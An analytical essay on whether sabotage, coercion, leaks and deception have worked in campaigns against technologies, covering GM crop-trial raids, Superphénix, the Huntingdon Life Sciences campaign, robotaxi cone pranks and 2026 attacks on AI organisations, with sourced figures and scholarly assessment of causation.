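# Sabotage, coercion, leaks and deception in campaigns to make technology safer

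## Which tactics are at issue and how their success can be judged

Some people who thought a technology was dangerous have gone beyond lawful protest and argument by wrecking equipment, intimidating suppliers, leaking documents or lying to get into buildings. In 1981 an animal rights activist volunteered at a laboratory in Silver Spring, Maryland, and photographed the neglected monkeys there. The scandal helped push Congress to tighten the federal rules on laboratory animals four years later. In January 1982 somebody fired five anti-tank rockets across the Rhône at Superphénix, a French nuclear reactor under construction. Officials reported minor damage to a concrete wall, according to NZPA's *Russian rockets hit plant*. The operators started the reactor in 1985.

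The fears behind such acts differ by field. Opponents of nuclear power feared accidents. Some opponents of Superphénix, a fast breeder (a type of reactor that can make more plutonium than it burns), also feared that it would supply plutonium for bombs. Campaigners against nuclear weapons feared nuclear war. People who pulled up genetically modified crops worried that altered genes would spread to other plants, or that the food would prove unsafe. Security researchers who published software flaws against the maker's wishes thought that makers were leaving their customers open to attack. With AI, the safety fear is that people will lose control of very capable systems, though anger about data centres and jobs often accompanies it.

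Animal research is an imperfect fit for this list. Its opponents object mainly on moral grounds to what experiments do to the animals, rather than claiming that the technology endangers anyone else. It still belongs here because these opponents tried nearly every tactic at issue, and because sociologists have studied one of their campaigns in unusual detail.

### The tactics

Sabotage means deliberately damaging or disabling equipment, experiments or infrastructure for a political or social aim. In *Nonviolence versus Capitalism*, Martin (2001) also applies the word when activists only move objects, such as a logging company's survey stakes.

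Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening or imposing harm instead of persuading them. Campaigners often put pressure on people who do not run the laboratory or reactor themselves. Secondary targeting is pressure on companies that deal with a target, such as its bank, and tertiary targeting is pressure on companies that deal with those companies. Sabotage becomes coercive when the owner of the damaged property has reason to expect more damage.

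A leak is the unauthorised release of confidential information by someone who had access to it, so burglars who steal files are not leakers. Deception means creating a false belief, either in an operator to gain access or in the public to gain support. An activist who lies on a job application may go on to publish accurate photographs, as happened in Silver Spring, whereas a campaigner who invents a danger introduces false claims into the public debate. An unauthorised test exposes a weakness by exploiting it without the operator's permission, as when intruders enter a nuclear site to prove that the guards would not stop them. In software, full disclosure means publishing the details of a flaw without waiting for the maker to repair it, while coordinated disclosure means telling the maker first and publishing after a repair or a deadline.

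Of these tactics, civil disobedience has the longest history in philosophy. The philosopher John Rawls defined it as "a public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually done to change a law or government policy (*John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*). Protesters need not break the law they object to, so people who oppose reactors can trespass without objecting to trespass law. On the most widely accepted account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, they also accept the legal consequences to show that they respect the rule of law in general. Whether this justifies their actions, morally or in court, is a separate dispute.

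These tactics can be sorted by how secret they are and by whether they do direct harm to nobody, to property or to people.

| | Harm to nobody | Harm to property | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open** | Blocking the gate of a reactor site and waiting for arrest | Hammering a dent into a missile's nosecone, then surrendering to police | Intimidating protests by a known group outside an employee's home |
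| **Secret** | Leaking internal documents; filming under a false identity | Firing rockets at an unfinished reactor | Beating a laboratory's chief executive on the way into the house |

Some actions don't fit neatly into one category. Members of Ploughshares, peace activists who hammer on missiles, plan in secret and then admit what they did, so their actions move from one category to another. The harm scale also leaves out indirect harm. Martin points out that a lawful boycott can bankrupt a business, which hurts people far more than a few broken windows do. Martin also worries that accepting one act could lead activists to accept riskier ones, such as going from destroying an unoccupied boat to destroying a building that is only probably unoccupied.

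Onlookers also don't sort acts the way this table does. Martin cites a survey of more than 1,000 American men in the early 1970s, in which over half thought that burning draft cards was violence and over half thought that police shooting looters was not. The researchers concluded that the men tended to reserve the word for dissenters they disliked. So most people can regard a campaign as violent even if it carefully avoids hurting anyone, and this can affect its legitimacy. Legitimacy here means the belief of an audience, whether the public, the state, experts or business, that a cause and its advocates deserve a hearing.

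### What the campaigners wanted

People who use the same tactic may have different aims. Some want to make a technology safer, as a researcher who publishes a flaw in a web browser generally does. Others want to end the technology. No improvement to Superphénix's containment wall would have satisfied someone who wanted no breeder reactors. Still others attack a technology to serve another cause. The standard example is the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. Martin argues that they were campaigning for a system that gave them decent work and income, and that the factory machines stood for the system that was destroying it. He thinks later writers misunderstood them.

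The animal movement contains the first two aims side by side. The *AEPA Report to Congress August 1993* (1993), by the US Departments of Justice and Agriculture, traces the split. The older welfare societies lobbied within the law for humane treatment and did not seek to end animal research. From the 1970s, a newer animal rights movement rejected the use of animals altogether. A law requiring bigger cages would be a win for the welfare societies, but for abolitionists it would be a consolation at best, and at worst it would make the practice look respectable. Anyone judging whether "the movement" succeeded therefore has to specify whose aim they are measuring.

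Sometimes nobody outside the group knows what the aim was. In September 2026 about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and vandals also hit a nearby AI company's building. Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, connects the damage with both dread of an AI doomsday and the backlash against data centres, which are separate grievances with different remedies. One slogan called on people to burn the data centres, which sounds like a wish to end something but is weak evidence of a motive.

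The April 2026 Molotov cocktail attack on the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, calls for even more caution. Two months later, police were still investigating whether the suspect had help, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*. At a hearing in July, a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing and details emerged about the accused man's mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). At that point, no court had established who carried out the attack or why.

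### Three tests of success

A campaign's success can be judged by whether the target gave in, whether practice or law changed lastingly, and how the campaign affected the cause's standing. Campaigners and their critics tend to conflate these, so it helps to ask about each separately.

These tests have a background in sociology. In *Was It Worth the Effort?*, a review of research on the effects of social movements, Giugni (1998) gives William Gamson most credit for systematic work. Gamson studied 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945 and scored each on "acceptance" and "new advantages". Acceptance meant that a group's opponents came to treat it as a valid spokesman for legitimate interests, and new advantages meant that the people it spoke for got something. A group that wins both has received a full response. One that wins only advantages has been pre-empted by its opponents,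 one that wins only acceptance has been co-opted by them, and one that wins neither has collapsed.

Standing is close to what Gamson meant by acceptance. But "new advantages" covers both quick and durable concessions, and the difference often matters a great deal for the tactics at issue here. Giugni describes Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward's thesis that American governments expand welfare relief during unrest and take it back once the unrest subsides. The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences, a British animal-testing company, followed a similar pattern. Ellefsen and Busher (2020), in *The Dynamics of Restraint in the Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty Campaign*, count over 250 companies that cut their links with Huntingdon under pressure, and in 2001 the company came close to bankruptcy. The campaign made its targets give way many times, but Huntingdon survived and its laboratory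 stayed open.

The success of technology campaigns is harder to judge because much of what they want is for something not to happen. Giugni reports that the political scientist Hanspeter Kriesi distinguishes between winning new advantages and preventing new disadvantages. A campaign's largest achievement may be a reactor that nobody orders or an experiment that nobody proposes, and either would leave researchers hardly any evidence.

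### Three arenas

A campaign's standing depends on whose opinion is being measured. Ellefsen's *Deepening the Explanation of Radical Flank Effects* (2018) studied the Huntingdon campaign in three arenas, business, the state and the public, and found that the same militant acts worked differently in each. The summary in Faunalytics' *Exploring Animal Advocacy And The 'Radical Flank Effect'* describes the sequence. The threats worked on businesses because dropping Huntingdon would hurt a supplier less than becoming a target. The public was repelled, and largely failed to distinguish the activists who committed the violence from those who did not, which let the government crack down with little opposition. As the crackdown made the campaign less frightening, firms began to deal with Huntingdon again. A loss in one arena can therefore eventually cancel a gain in another.

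A tactic can look effective when judged only by its effect on the target, yet bring condemnation on the wider movement. In 2004, in an action outside the Huntingdon campaign, a clandestine group stole a woman's remains from her grave because her son-in-law co-owned a farm that bred guinea pigs for experiments. The group said it would return the remains when the farm stopped breeding the animals. Ellefsen and Busher record that the owners eventually conceded, but also that the theft drew widespread public condemnation, which spilled over onto the Huntingdon campaign and the wider movement.

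That spillover is one form of what sociologists call the radical flank effect, the gain or loss that moderates in a movement experience because others in it have more extreme methods or demands. In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines ties the word "radical" to how legitimate outside audiences consider a group's aims, rhetoric and tactics, so a group may count as radical in one decade or country and moderate in another. A society that writes letters may look reasonable next to people who burn laboratories, and officials may prefer to deal with it. Or the public may associate the two and trust neither. Chenoweth and Schock (2017) describe a case from the Texas women's movement in which moderates gained by publicly distancing themselves from radicals, which suggests that the outcome depends partly on what the moderates do. Research on whether gains or losses prevail is inconsistent.

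### Why cause and effect are hard to establish

Giugni and Bosi, in *The Impact of Protest Movements on the Establishment*, write that the main challenge for researchers in their field is linking what movements do to what later changes. The evidence has gaps even in cases that look easy. In 1995 Shell planned to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation in the North Sea. Greenpeace called a boycott, sales dropped within days and Shell abandoned the plan. Giugni still does not rule out that a third party, such as a politician, changed the company's mind.

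The sociologist Charles Tilly pictured the problem, in a scheme that Giugni reproduces, as three overlapping circles: what a movement demands, what its actions cause, and what outside events cause. A movement can take full credit only for outcomes that it demanded and that its actions caused without help from outside events. It shares the credit if outside events also contributed, and sometimes outside events alone deliver what it demanded. Superphénix illustrates the difficulty. The French government decided to close it in the late 1990s, after years of technical trouble and an election that brought the Greens into the governing coalition. The people behind the rockets got the closure they wanted, but it would take a great deal of evidence to show that the rockets contributed to it.

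Moderate success can also cause militancy. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) note in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* that radicals may turn to extreme tactics as a last resort because moderates are already winning the public over. Someone who compares movements afterwards will see militancy and moderate success together and may wrongly conclude that the militancy caused the success. This may be part of why the older statistics on violence disagree so badly. Gamson found that groups that used violence did better on both measures. According to Giugni, studies of strikes found that violent ones succeeded less often than peaceful ones in Italy between 1878 and 1903, but that violence was associated with success in France.

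Many saboteurs never admit what they did, so a count of known incidents includes only the acts that somebody noticed, attributed and reported. Counts also differ in what they include. The Department of Justice found 313 animal rights incidents in the United States between 1977 and June 1993, most of them minor vandalism or other acts that no federal statute covered. According to Ellefsen and Busher, British police reported around 1,200 animal research incidents for 2006 alone, but that figure includes lawful protests, and only about a quarter of the incidents were criminal.

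Almost everyone who supplies the information also has a stake in it. Activists want their acts to look powerful. Companies may play damage down to reassure investors, or play it up to get police protection and new laws. The Department of Justice generally could not quantify the effects of the attacks it studied, and relied on anecdotes and case studies from the targeted industries, government agencies and the police. After the attack on Superphénix, The Christian Science Monitor's *Rockets fired at site of A-plant in France* reported that police had described the damage as limited. The Multinational Monitor's *French Nuclear Reactor Hit by Protest Missiles* (1982) reported a 14-inch hole in a wall three and a half feet thick, and added that the authorities had not released full details. Both accounts may be accurate, since an engineer could consider a hole a third of the way through an unfinished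 wall minor while a neighbour found it alarming.

Motives are even harder to check than damage. Many of the firms that dropped Huntingdon said they had done so on ethical grounds, but Huntingdon's executives told Ellefsen that the real reason was fear. Most researchers would probably believe the executives, since a company that has just been threatened has good reason to hide that it gave in. But Huntingdon also had a reason to prefer this explanation, because losing partners to intimidation is less embarrassing than losing them because critics had persuaded them.

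Researchers can be biased too. Giugni suspects that the activist past of many scholars has made them eager to find the causes of success and failure, and Ellefsen (2017), in *Taking Sides*, discusses "temporary bias" during fieldwork among radical movements. Most of the people interviewed for Ellefsen and Busher's study were also on the activist side, with twenty activists, two police representatives and one Huntingdon director.

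Still, a causal claim deserves more trust if the activists made a specific demand beforehand, if the target met that demand and did little else, and if the target confirms the activists' account against its own interest. It helps most if similar targets that nobody attacked carried on as before. The guinea pig farm meets the first condition about as well as any case can, since the thieves had stated their demand. The cause of Huntingdon's near-bankruptcy is less clear, because lawful demonstrations, threats and property damage were all going on at once, and we can't know what would have happened in 2001 with only the demonstrations.

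## Destroying experiments and equipment, from crop trials to AI offices

Field trials of genetically modified (GM) crops are easy to wreck and slow to replace. Researchers plant a small plot outdoors to find out whether the plants behave there as they did in the greenhouse. If somebody tramples the plot in June, the researchers usually can't sow again until the following year, and vines or trees take longer. A doctoral student who was counting on the harvest may never get the data. The next trial will be more expensive because it will need fences and guards. The raid may also deter other researchers from planting at all, which is presumably what campaigners who want to end the technology care about most.

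### Raids on European trials

*The GMO case in France* (Kuntz, 2014) dates the start of the French campaign to 17 June 1997, when green activists and members of the Confédération Paysanne, a radical farmers' union, destroyed a rapeseed trial belonging to the seed company Monsanto. By 1999 activists were also raiding public research. After a Paris court ruling in 2001, the government began publishing the locations of trials, as activists had campaigned for it to do, and the plots became much easier to find. Kuntz counts 25 wrecked trials in the summer of 2003.

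Kuntz, a plant biologist at France's national research agency and a fierce critic of the activists, has compiled a list of raids. According to ISAAA's *GM Research Vandalized in Europe* (2010), it contains more than 70 acts of vandalism against university or government GM research in Germany, Britain, France and Switzerland. The list excludes company trials, so the total must be higher.

German federal police registered 210 politically motivated offences connected with genetic engineering between 2005 and 2010, according to Farming Monthly's *Field trials with GM potatoes and wheat destroyed*. The same article reports that Germany had 80 field trials of GM crops in 2007 and 16 in 2011. Opponents destroyed about half of the trials in 2009, and six of the 2011 trials by mid-July of that year. In two raids that month, masked attackers overpowered the guards.

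### How much of the decline did the raids cause?

In an appeal published by BDP, the German plant breeders' association, the institutions that ran the German trials called the shrinking number of trials a dramatic consequence of the vandals' destruction.

But the drop from 80 to 16 is unreliable. The appeal's table lists 80 sites in 2007, where researchers were testing 28 traits. It lists 39 sites in 2008 and 36 in 2009. One trial can occupy several sites, so if the 16 refers to trials, as the wording suggests, the two numbers aren't comparable. There were also unusually many sites in 2007. In *Schlechte Erfahrungen mit dem Gentechnik Gesetz*, the Green politician Höhn told the German parliament that there had been only 13 sites in 2004, so there may have been no drop from that year.

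Companies gave various reasons for leaving. After activists destroyed a wheat trial at Bernburg in 2004, the Swiss company Syngenta said it would review whether to keep testing in Germany, according to GMWatch's *Syngenta may pull out of Germany as GM crops sabotaged* (2004). This is unusually direct evidence of deterrence, though Syngenta announced only a review. The chemical company BASF did withdraw, but its spokesperson said in IBB Netzwerk's *BASF beerdigt Gentechnik-Kartoffel-Projekte* that it had no reason to test its GM potatoes there because it no longer sought European approval for them. The article mentions repeated attacks on fields, but also a very long approval process, mishaps, and how little land farmers had planted with BASF's one approved potato.

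Figures for the whole European Union also suggest that markets and public opinion drove the decline in crop trials. Bundschuh, in *Freisetzungsversuche im Fokus*, counted 831 approved trial applications between 2003 and 2014. Approvals fell every year after 2009 and reached 12 in 2014. Bundschuh attributes the fall to broad public criticism and to companies pulling back. Research by public institutions shrank only slightly, and they ran nine of the 12 trials approved in 2014. If raids had been the main cause, one would expect public research to have shrunk more than company research, since a university can probably afford fewer guards than a multinational. Companies also needed customers, and *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* notes that shops in most EU countries stocked almost no labelled GM food. Bundschuh was writing for a group that criticises genetic engineering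 and might prefer to credit the public over vandals, but that preference would not explain why companies cut back more than public institutions.

Governments could also stop GM crop trials without any sabotage. Italy had 300 trials between 1992 and 2004 and then almost none for twenty years. In *The history of GM crops in Italy*, Defez, Errigo and colleagues (2024) blame a 2005 law that banned planting without an official "experimental protocol", because the agriculture ministry never approved one. One old trial of cherry, olive and kiwi trees continued on renewed permits until 2012, when its lead researcher had to destroy the trees just as they were starting to produce results.

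French farmers expanded their planting of an insect-resistant GM maize from about 490 hectares in 2005 to 21,200 in 2007, while activists were attacking fields and grain stores. They stopped when the government banned the crop in 2008. France's last GM trial, of poplars, ended in 2013 because the agriculture minister did not answer a request to extend it. German trials continued until 2017, and *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops* (Ricroch, Desachy and colleagues, 2024) attributes their end to a political choice by the government, made without changing the rules.

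The raids could still have mattered by making politicians nervous. Kuntz, one of Ricroch's co-authors, argues that French ministers kept giving way to intimidation and that each concession encouraged activists to ask for more. Defez and colleagues say that fear of environmentalist protests blocked trials in the Netherlands. The raids probably ended some public projects and made governments more reluctant, but they probably explain much less of the companies' departure.

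### Security costs in Switzerland

The cost of protecting trials is easier to measure than deterrence. Bernauer, Tribaldos and colleagues (2011), in *Government regulation and public opposition create high additional costs for field trials*, examined the accounts of a Swiss programme that tested GM wheat at two sites from 2008 to 2010. For every euro spent on research, another 78 cents went on security, 31 cents on biosafety measures such as bird nets and tests for stray pollen, and 17 cents on government supervision. The trials therefore cost more than twice what they would have without regulation or opposition.

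Much of the security spending followed a raid in June 2008, when attackers damaged a major part of the wheat trial near Zurich. The site then had a single fence, cameras, and a guard only at night and on weekends. Setting the experiment up again would have cost about €183,000. The government then added €1.46 million for security, about eight times as much, which helped pay for double fences, motion sensors and a guard with a dog around the clock. Two later attacks on the other site, near Lausanne, did no damage.

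Bernauer and colleagues attribute only part of these costs to activists. Swiss rules require researchers to publish a trial's exact location, which helps attackers find it, so some of the security spending is arguably a cost of regulation. They also measure costs against a baseline of no regulation and no opposition, which they admit is artificial.

They predicted that Swiss field trials were unlikely to continue without a permanent protected site, where many experiments could share one fence. The government set one up, as *Fighting GM crop vandalism with a government-protected research site* (2013) describes, and Swiss researchers were still testing barley, maize and wheat behind fences in 2022 and 2023. Although the Swiss raid was expensive for the researchers, the damaged programme still produced results. *Field trials with genetically modified powdery mildew-resistant wheat* reports that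 several of the programme's wheat lines resisted mildew significantly better than the controls.

### The vines at Colmar

At Colmar, in the wine region of Alsace, the French agricultural research institute INRA tried to protect a trial of genetically modified vines by letting sceptics help design it. The vines were meant to withstand fanleaf virus, which often kills the plants and is spread by tiny soil worms called nematodes. Regulators had banned the pesticides that growers used against the worms. INRA engineered rootstocks, the lower part of a grafted vine, to resist the virus, and grafted ordinary vines on top. An earlier trial in Champagne had suggested that these rootstocks could delay infection by at least three years. That trial ended when INRA's partners pulled out after a satirical weekly ran a story about GM bubbles in champagne.

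*"Interactive Technology Assessment" and Beyond* (Lemaire, Moneyron and Masson, 2010) describes the second attempt. A local committee first met in 2003 and included winegrowers, a consumer association, a nature society, a neighbour of the site and the Confédération Paysanne, the union whose members had wrecked Monsanto's rapeseed. Most of the committee opposed GM crops and never changed their minds. At the first meeting, a winegrower asked whether a nematode could pick up a gene from the roots and spread it. The researcher in charge replied that the question made no scientific sense. The chair insisted that the committee would try to answer every question with research, and INRA buried a fine membrane under the plot to keep the nematodes in. The committee also had the flower heads removed from all 1,588 plants, although only 70 had GM rootstocks and none could have produced GM flowers.

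In September 2009 one person sawed the vines off their rootstocks. The committee unanimously asked for the trial to restart, and because the rootstocks were still alive, INRA grafted new vines onto them. In August 2010 a group of 65 activists uprooted the plants, so INRA could not repair the trial again. Government ministers visited the field and promised to fund a restart, but Kuntz wrote in 2014 that the research had since been abandoned. The prosecution of the activists went on in the French courts for years.

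The activists got what they wanted from the target, but the raids did little to improve their reputation. After the 2009 attack, the committee received written support from many people and groups, including an organic farming association and a Green senator. Lemaire and colleagues report that most reactions in 2010 also favoured INRA, but they worked on the project themselves and so had a reason to notice supportive responses.

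At Colmar, the committee seems to have done quite well with the people it consulted, but it had no control over activists who had never agreed to take part. Only one of the 65 raiders was a winegrower. Kuntz nevertheless takes Colmar as proof that giving opponents a part in research doesn't work.

### Safety data and the fear of release

Many of the ruined trials were meant to test whether GM crops are safe, so destroying them looks self-defeating for anyone who complains that the crops are untested. According to ISAAA, most of the experiments on Kuntz's list had this purpose. GMWatch's *More attacks on coexistence trial field* reported that one German field activists damaged in 2007 belonged to a government programme on whether GM and conventional maize could grow near each other without mixing.

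The potatoes and wheat attacked in the German raids of July 2011 belonged to a project that was developing cheaper ways to assess the risks of GM plants. Approval took up to ten years and cost more than €10 million, so only large corporations could afford it, and their dominance was one of the activists' main complaints. Cheaper tests might have let smaller breeders compete. But an activist who wanted no GM crops could answer that cheaper approval was a reason to attack the project, because it would also bring more of them to market.

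Opponents also reply that the trials themselves are unsafe. Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, the group for which Bundschuh wrote, argues that field trials are a dangerous source of gene spread. Commercial GM crops contain a few well-studied genetic changes that are easy to detect, while trials put hundreds or thousands of different plants outdoors each year, with changes that scientists know less about. On this view, even a trial that measures whether genes escape could let them escape. In 2005, activists destroyed French plots of maize engineered to produce medicines, and GMWatch's *Four pharm crop trials trashed in France* (2005) called growing such crops in the open the "truly criminal act".

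The strength of this reply depends on the plant and the precautions. It has some force against maize or rapeseed that sheds pollen near farmland, since safety distances reduce the risk of spread but don't remove it. It was weak at Colmar because the vines had no flowers and a membrane lay under the soil. It also can't explain why activists destroyed a French public institute's GM rice in 1999, since it was growing in a greenhouse.

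Some opponents of GM crops were not mainly worried about safety. At a French public debate in 2002, Greenpeace's representative, Bruno Rebelle, was asked why the group feared GM crops. He answered, "We are not afraid of GMOs", and explained that they suited a kind of society that Greenpeace did not want. People who object on these grounds lose nothing when a raid destroys safety data. But campaigners who present a raid as a safety measure may be giving the public a reason that is not their own.

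### Plants that were not genetically modified

With no GM plots left in France, activists moved on to other crops. In May 2014 they ruined more than a hectare of experimental rapeseed in western France, and an engineer at the institute that ran the trial said none of the plants was GM, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Anti-GMO activists destroy rapeseed trial crops in France to protest mutagenesis* (2014). In 2020 about sixty people destroyed two hectares of sunflowers near Rodez. In their leaflet they criticized herbicide-resistant seeds, but breeders were developing these sunflowers to resist a fungus so that farmers could spray less, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Non-GMO pest-resistant sunflower field destroyed by French anti-biotech 'Volunteer Reapers'* (2020).

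Some of these raids were not simple mistakes, because the activists object to mutagenesis, in which breeders use chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations. They call the resulting plants "hidden GMOs". But a saboteur working quickly in a field can't check the plants' genetics, and a wrong guess destroys work the saboteur might have supported.

Opponents of these crops achieved more in court than by raiding fields. Nine French organisations brought a case over herbicide-tolerant rapeseed produced by mutagenesis, and it reached the EU's Court of Justice. In 2018 the court exempted older mutagenesis techniques from the EU's GM law but ruled that the law covers plants made by gene editing, which changes DNA at chosen points. Gene-edited crops throughout the EU therefore had to go through an expensive approval process.

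### Projects that survived an attack

Vandals destroyed GM trials at Rothamsted Research, an agricultural institute north of London, in the late 1990s. In 2012 the institute planted wheat engineered to give off the scent that aphids release when alarmed, which scientists hoped would repel aphids and attract the wasps that prey on them. A group called Take the Flour Back announced that it would "decontaminate" the field. The scientists publicly asked the protesters to leave the plot alone, and police kept them out on the day of the protest.

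The researchers finished the experiment. Indoor tests had been promising, but over two years of trials the wheat was no better than ordinary wheat at repelling aphids or attracting wasps (Napier, 2025, *How to eat an idea*). If the protesters had pulled up the wheat, its inventors could have gone on believing in it and might have spent years seeking permission to plant it again. Napier, who works at Rothamsted, thinks worries about vandalism and researchers' fear of failure have probably held back many other discoveries, but gives no count.

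Golden Rice contains added genes that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. In August 2013 several hundred people pulled up a trial plot in the Philippine province of Camarines Sur. The International Rice Research Institute, which was developing the rice with the Philippine government's own rice institute, had plots elsewhere and carried on. The uprooting delayed the project very little compared with two later setbacks. In 2014 the institute reported that the version it was testing yielded less than ordinary local rice, and developers switched to another version. The Philippines approved Golden Rice as food in 2019 and for cultivation in 2021, but in April 2024 a Philippine appeals court revoked the permit to grow it after farmers' and environmental groups petitioned against it.

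Vandals attacked two trials of gene-edited plants in Italy after parliament cleared the way for such trials in 2023, with support from all three of the country's main farming organisations. On 13 May 2024 researchers planted rice that they had edited to resist a fungus, and vandals wrecked the field about five weeks later. Some plants recovered and set seed, which the scientists planned to analyse. Defez and colleagues, some of whom ran the trial, report that the attack made prime-time television news and won the researchers abundant sympathy. In September 2024 the authorities allowed a second trial, of vines edited to resist mildew, near Verona. Vandals destroyed the vines in February 2025. Öko-Progressives Netzwerk's *Vandalism and destruction of agricultural research* condemned both attacks as an assault on academic freedom by people obstructing more sustainable farming. The network is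 itself an environmental group, so its statement is some evidence that the attacks divided people who share environmental aims.

A 2015 EU directive let member states ban the cultivation of GM crops on grounds other than health or the environment, and 19 of them did so. In July 2023, however, the European Commission proposed simpler rules for gene-edited plants that breeders could also have produced by conventional methods. The two Italian attacks did not stop this plan. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on it in December 2025, after both attacks had taken place.

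### Arson, traffic cones and broken windows

On the last night of 1999, members of the Earth Liberation Front, a clandestine network of environmental saboteurs, burned part of Agriculture Hall at Michigan State University. Their target was an office that promoted crop biotechnology in developing countries. In May 2001 other members set fire to the Center for Urban Horticulture at the University of Washington because of Toby Bradshaw's research on poplars. Bradshaw said the trees were ordinary hybrids. The fire also destroyed the work of colleagues who had nothing to do with genetic engineering. The university rebuilt the centre, biotechnology research continued at both universities, and several of the arsonists went to prison.

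Unlike uprooting rapeseed, setting fires also endangers firefighters and anyone still in the building. Because the arsonists hid, they could not defend the fires publicly under their own names. José Bové, the best-known of the French crop destroyers, acted openly. He won support from much of the French left and later a seat in the European Parliament. Part of that support came from his attack on a McDonald's and his trade union politics, so his career does not show how people judged crop destruction alone.

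In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco used a mild form of sabotage against driverless taxis, putting traffic cones on them to immobilise them until somebody removed the cones. The group, Safe Street Rebel, complained that the cars blocked emergency vehicles and that companies were experimenting on public streets. Its pranks drew worldwide press coverage, but in August state regulators allowed Cruise and Waymo to sell rides across the city at all hours.

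Cruise's business collapsed anyway. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended the company's driverless permits and accused it of misrepresenting how safe its cars were, and at the end of 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi service. Waymo kept operating and expanded. The activists can fairly say they had warned about safety, but the accident and Cruise's handling of it explain the suspension much better than the cones do.

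The attack on Mila, the Montreal AI institute, left broken windows and graffiti. The Canadian Press' *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (2026) reported that officers arrested a 25-year-old woman nearby that night. They later released her without conditions, according to Wilkins. Breaking an office's windows disrupts AI research less than uprooting a plot disrupts a crop trial, because programmers can keep copies of their code and data elsewhere. Wrecking specialised computers would cost far more, but an owner with insurance and spare capacity might still lose less time than a botanist who has to wait until spring to replant.

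The motive remains unclear. The attack happened as an AI summit was opening in the city, according to Global News' *10 people suspected of vandalism at AI institute in Montreal* (2026), so the vandals may have wanted attention. Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning that people could lose control of AI, so the institute is a strange target for anyone who shares that fear. But the vandals may not have known or cared who founded it.

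## Threatening suppliers and investors: the campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences

Huntingdon Life Sciences tested drugs and chemicals on animals for other companies at sites in Cambridgeshire, Suffolk and New Jersey. Unlike crop trials in open fields, its laboratories could be walled and guarded. Greg Avery, who helped found Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) in 1999, told a newspaper that the people inside didn't care if activists shouted at them. So SHAC spent much of the next 15 years pressuring businesses that dealt with Huntingdon, such as its banks, customers and cleaners.

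### Why a supplier gives way

Huntingdon had to resist SHAC or close, but a cleaning company with dozens of other contracts could get SHAC to leave it alone by writing a letter to say it was dropping Huntingdon.

As an invented example, suppose that fifty firms supply a laboratory and each makes £4,000 a year from it. The activists have enough people to target five firms a year, and each target loses £30,000 to repairs, guards and wasted time. A supplier's chance of being targeted is one in ten, so its expected loss is £3,000, and an owner who cared only about money would keep the contract. But if half of the owners are too nervous to stay, the activists have only 25 firms to choose from. The chance doubles to one in five and the expected loss rises to £6,000. Every remaining supplier now has a financial reason to leave, although the activists are doing no more than before.

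The laboratory could offer its suppliers more money. With 25 suppliers left, it would have to add at least £2,000 a year to each contract. With ten left, each supplier's expected loss would be £15,000, and the laboratory would have to add £11,000. A manager who comes home to find protesters in the garden may also refuse to continue for any amount of money. The laboratory can replace any one caterer but not all its suppliers, and only a few firms offer banking or insurance on the scale it needs.

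Tertiary targeting applies the same calculation one step further from Huntingdon. In 2010 SHAC believed that an investment company, Fortress, had secretly lent Huntingdon $70 million. Fortress was looking for a $440 million loan, so SHAC asked supporters to email the four banks that might provide it. *Assessing the challenge of policing animal rights extremism in the UK* (Mills, 2012) reproduces the appeal. Mills, a police officer in a national unit that dealt with such campaigns, counted 287 incidents affecting 41 finance companies between 2006 and 2009. Most were demonstrations, many of them presumably lawful.

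### The breeders, 1990–1999

SHAC's founders had learned their methods on smaller businesses. In the 1980s and early 1990s, British animal liberation activists attacked targets across the country, some with letter bombs and incendiary devices. During the 1990s they began to focus on one business at a time, and Ellefsen and Busher list five establishments that closed: two rabbit breeders, a beagle breeder, a farm belonging to Oxford University and, in 1999, Hillgrove, which bred cats for laboratories.

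The beagle breeder, Consort, was a small family company. Activists protested lawfully by day, while others attacked the property at night. Consort closed in 1997, ten months into the campaign, after unknown people tied the owner's wife to a tree with a bag over her head. At the Hillgrove cat farm, a letter bomb injured the owner, who offered to sell the cats to the campaigners for £200,000. They refused to pay what they called blood money, and the farm closed anyway.

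These were clear victories, and activists learned from them that persistence worked. But Mills thinks the government let small breeders close because it hadn't understood how much the drug industry relied on them. If so, the activists learned this from fights in which the state had barely taken part.

### Close to bankruptcy, 1999–2001

SHAC vowed to close Huntingdon within three years. Its open organisation researched the company, chose targets and published their details. Separate secret groups damaged property and sent threats. Many of them identified with the Animal Liberation Front (ALF), a name that any activist could use for illegal actions. Between 2000 and 2002, protesters also held about 850 lawful demonstrations outside the two British sites, ranging in size from four people to a thousand.

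SHAC's organisers obtained the names of investors who had held Huntingdon shares anonymously. One was the pension fund of the governing Labour Party, which quickly ordered its shares sold. After protests outside the homes of fund managers, somebody put 32 million shares on the market at a penny each. The Royal Bank of Scotland, which had lent Huntingdon £25 million, withdrew its banking services.

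Some firms dropped Huntingdon after very little pressure. One activist told Ellefsen and Busher about ten people who went to a company's champagne reception in London, where one of them kicked over a table. The police threw him out without arresting him. The activist recalled that the next day's Financial Times carried terrified witnesses' accounts of people running through the lobby and hitting guests, and that the company dropped Huntingdon. If the story is accurate, the newspaper coverage did more to frighten other investors than the ten activists could have done alone.

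SHAC wasn't responsible for all of the collapse in Huntingdon's share price, though. The shares had traded at £1.13 in 1997, when a television programme showed undercover film of staff beating beagles. By Avery's account, they were down to 17p when SHAC's organisers looked into the company's finances, and Huntingdon was "already in a financial mess". So about 85 per cent of the fall had happened before the campaign against investors began.

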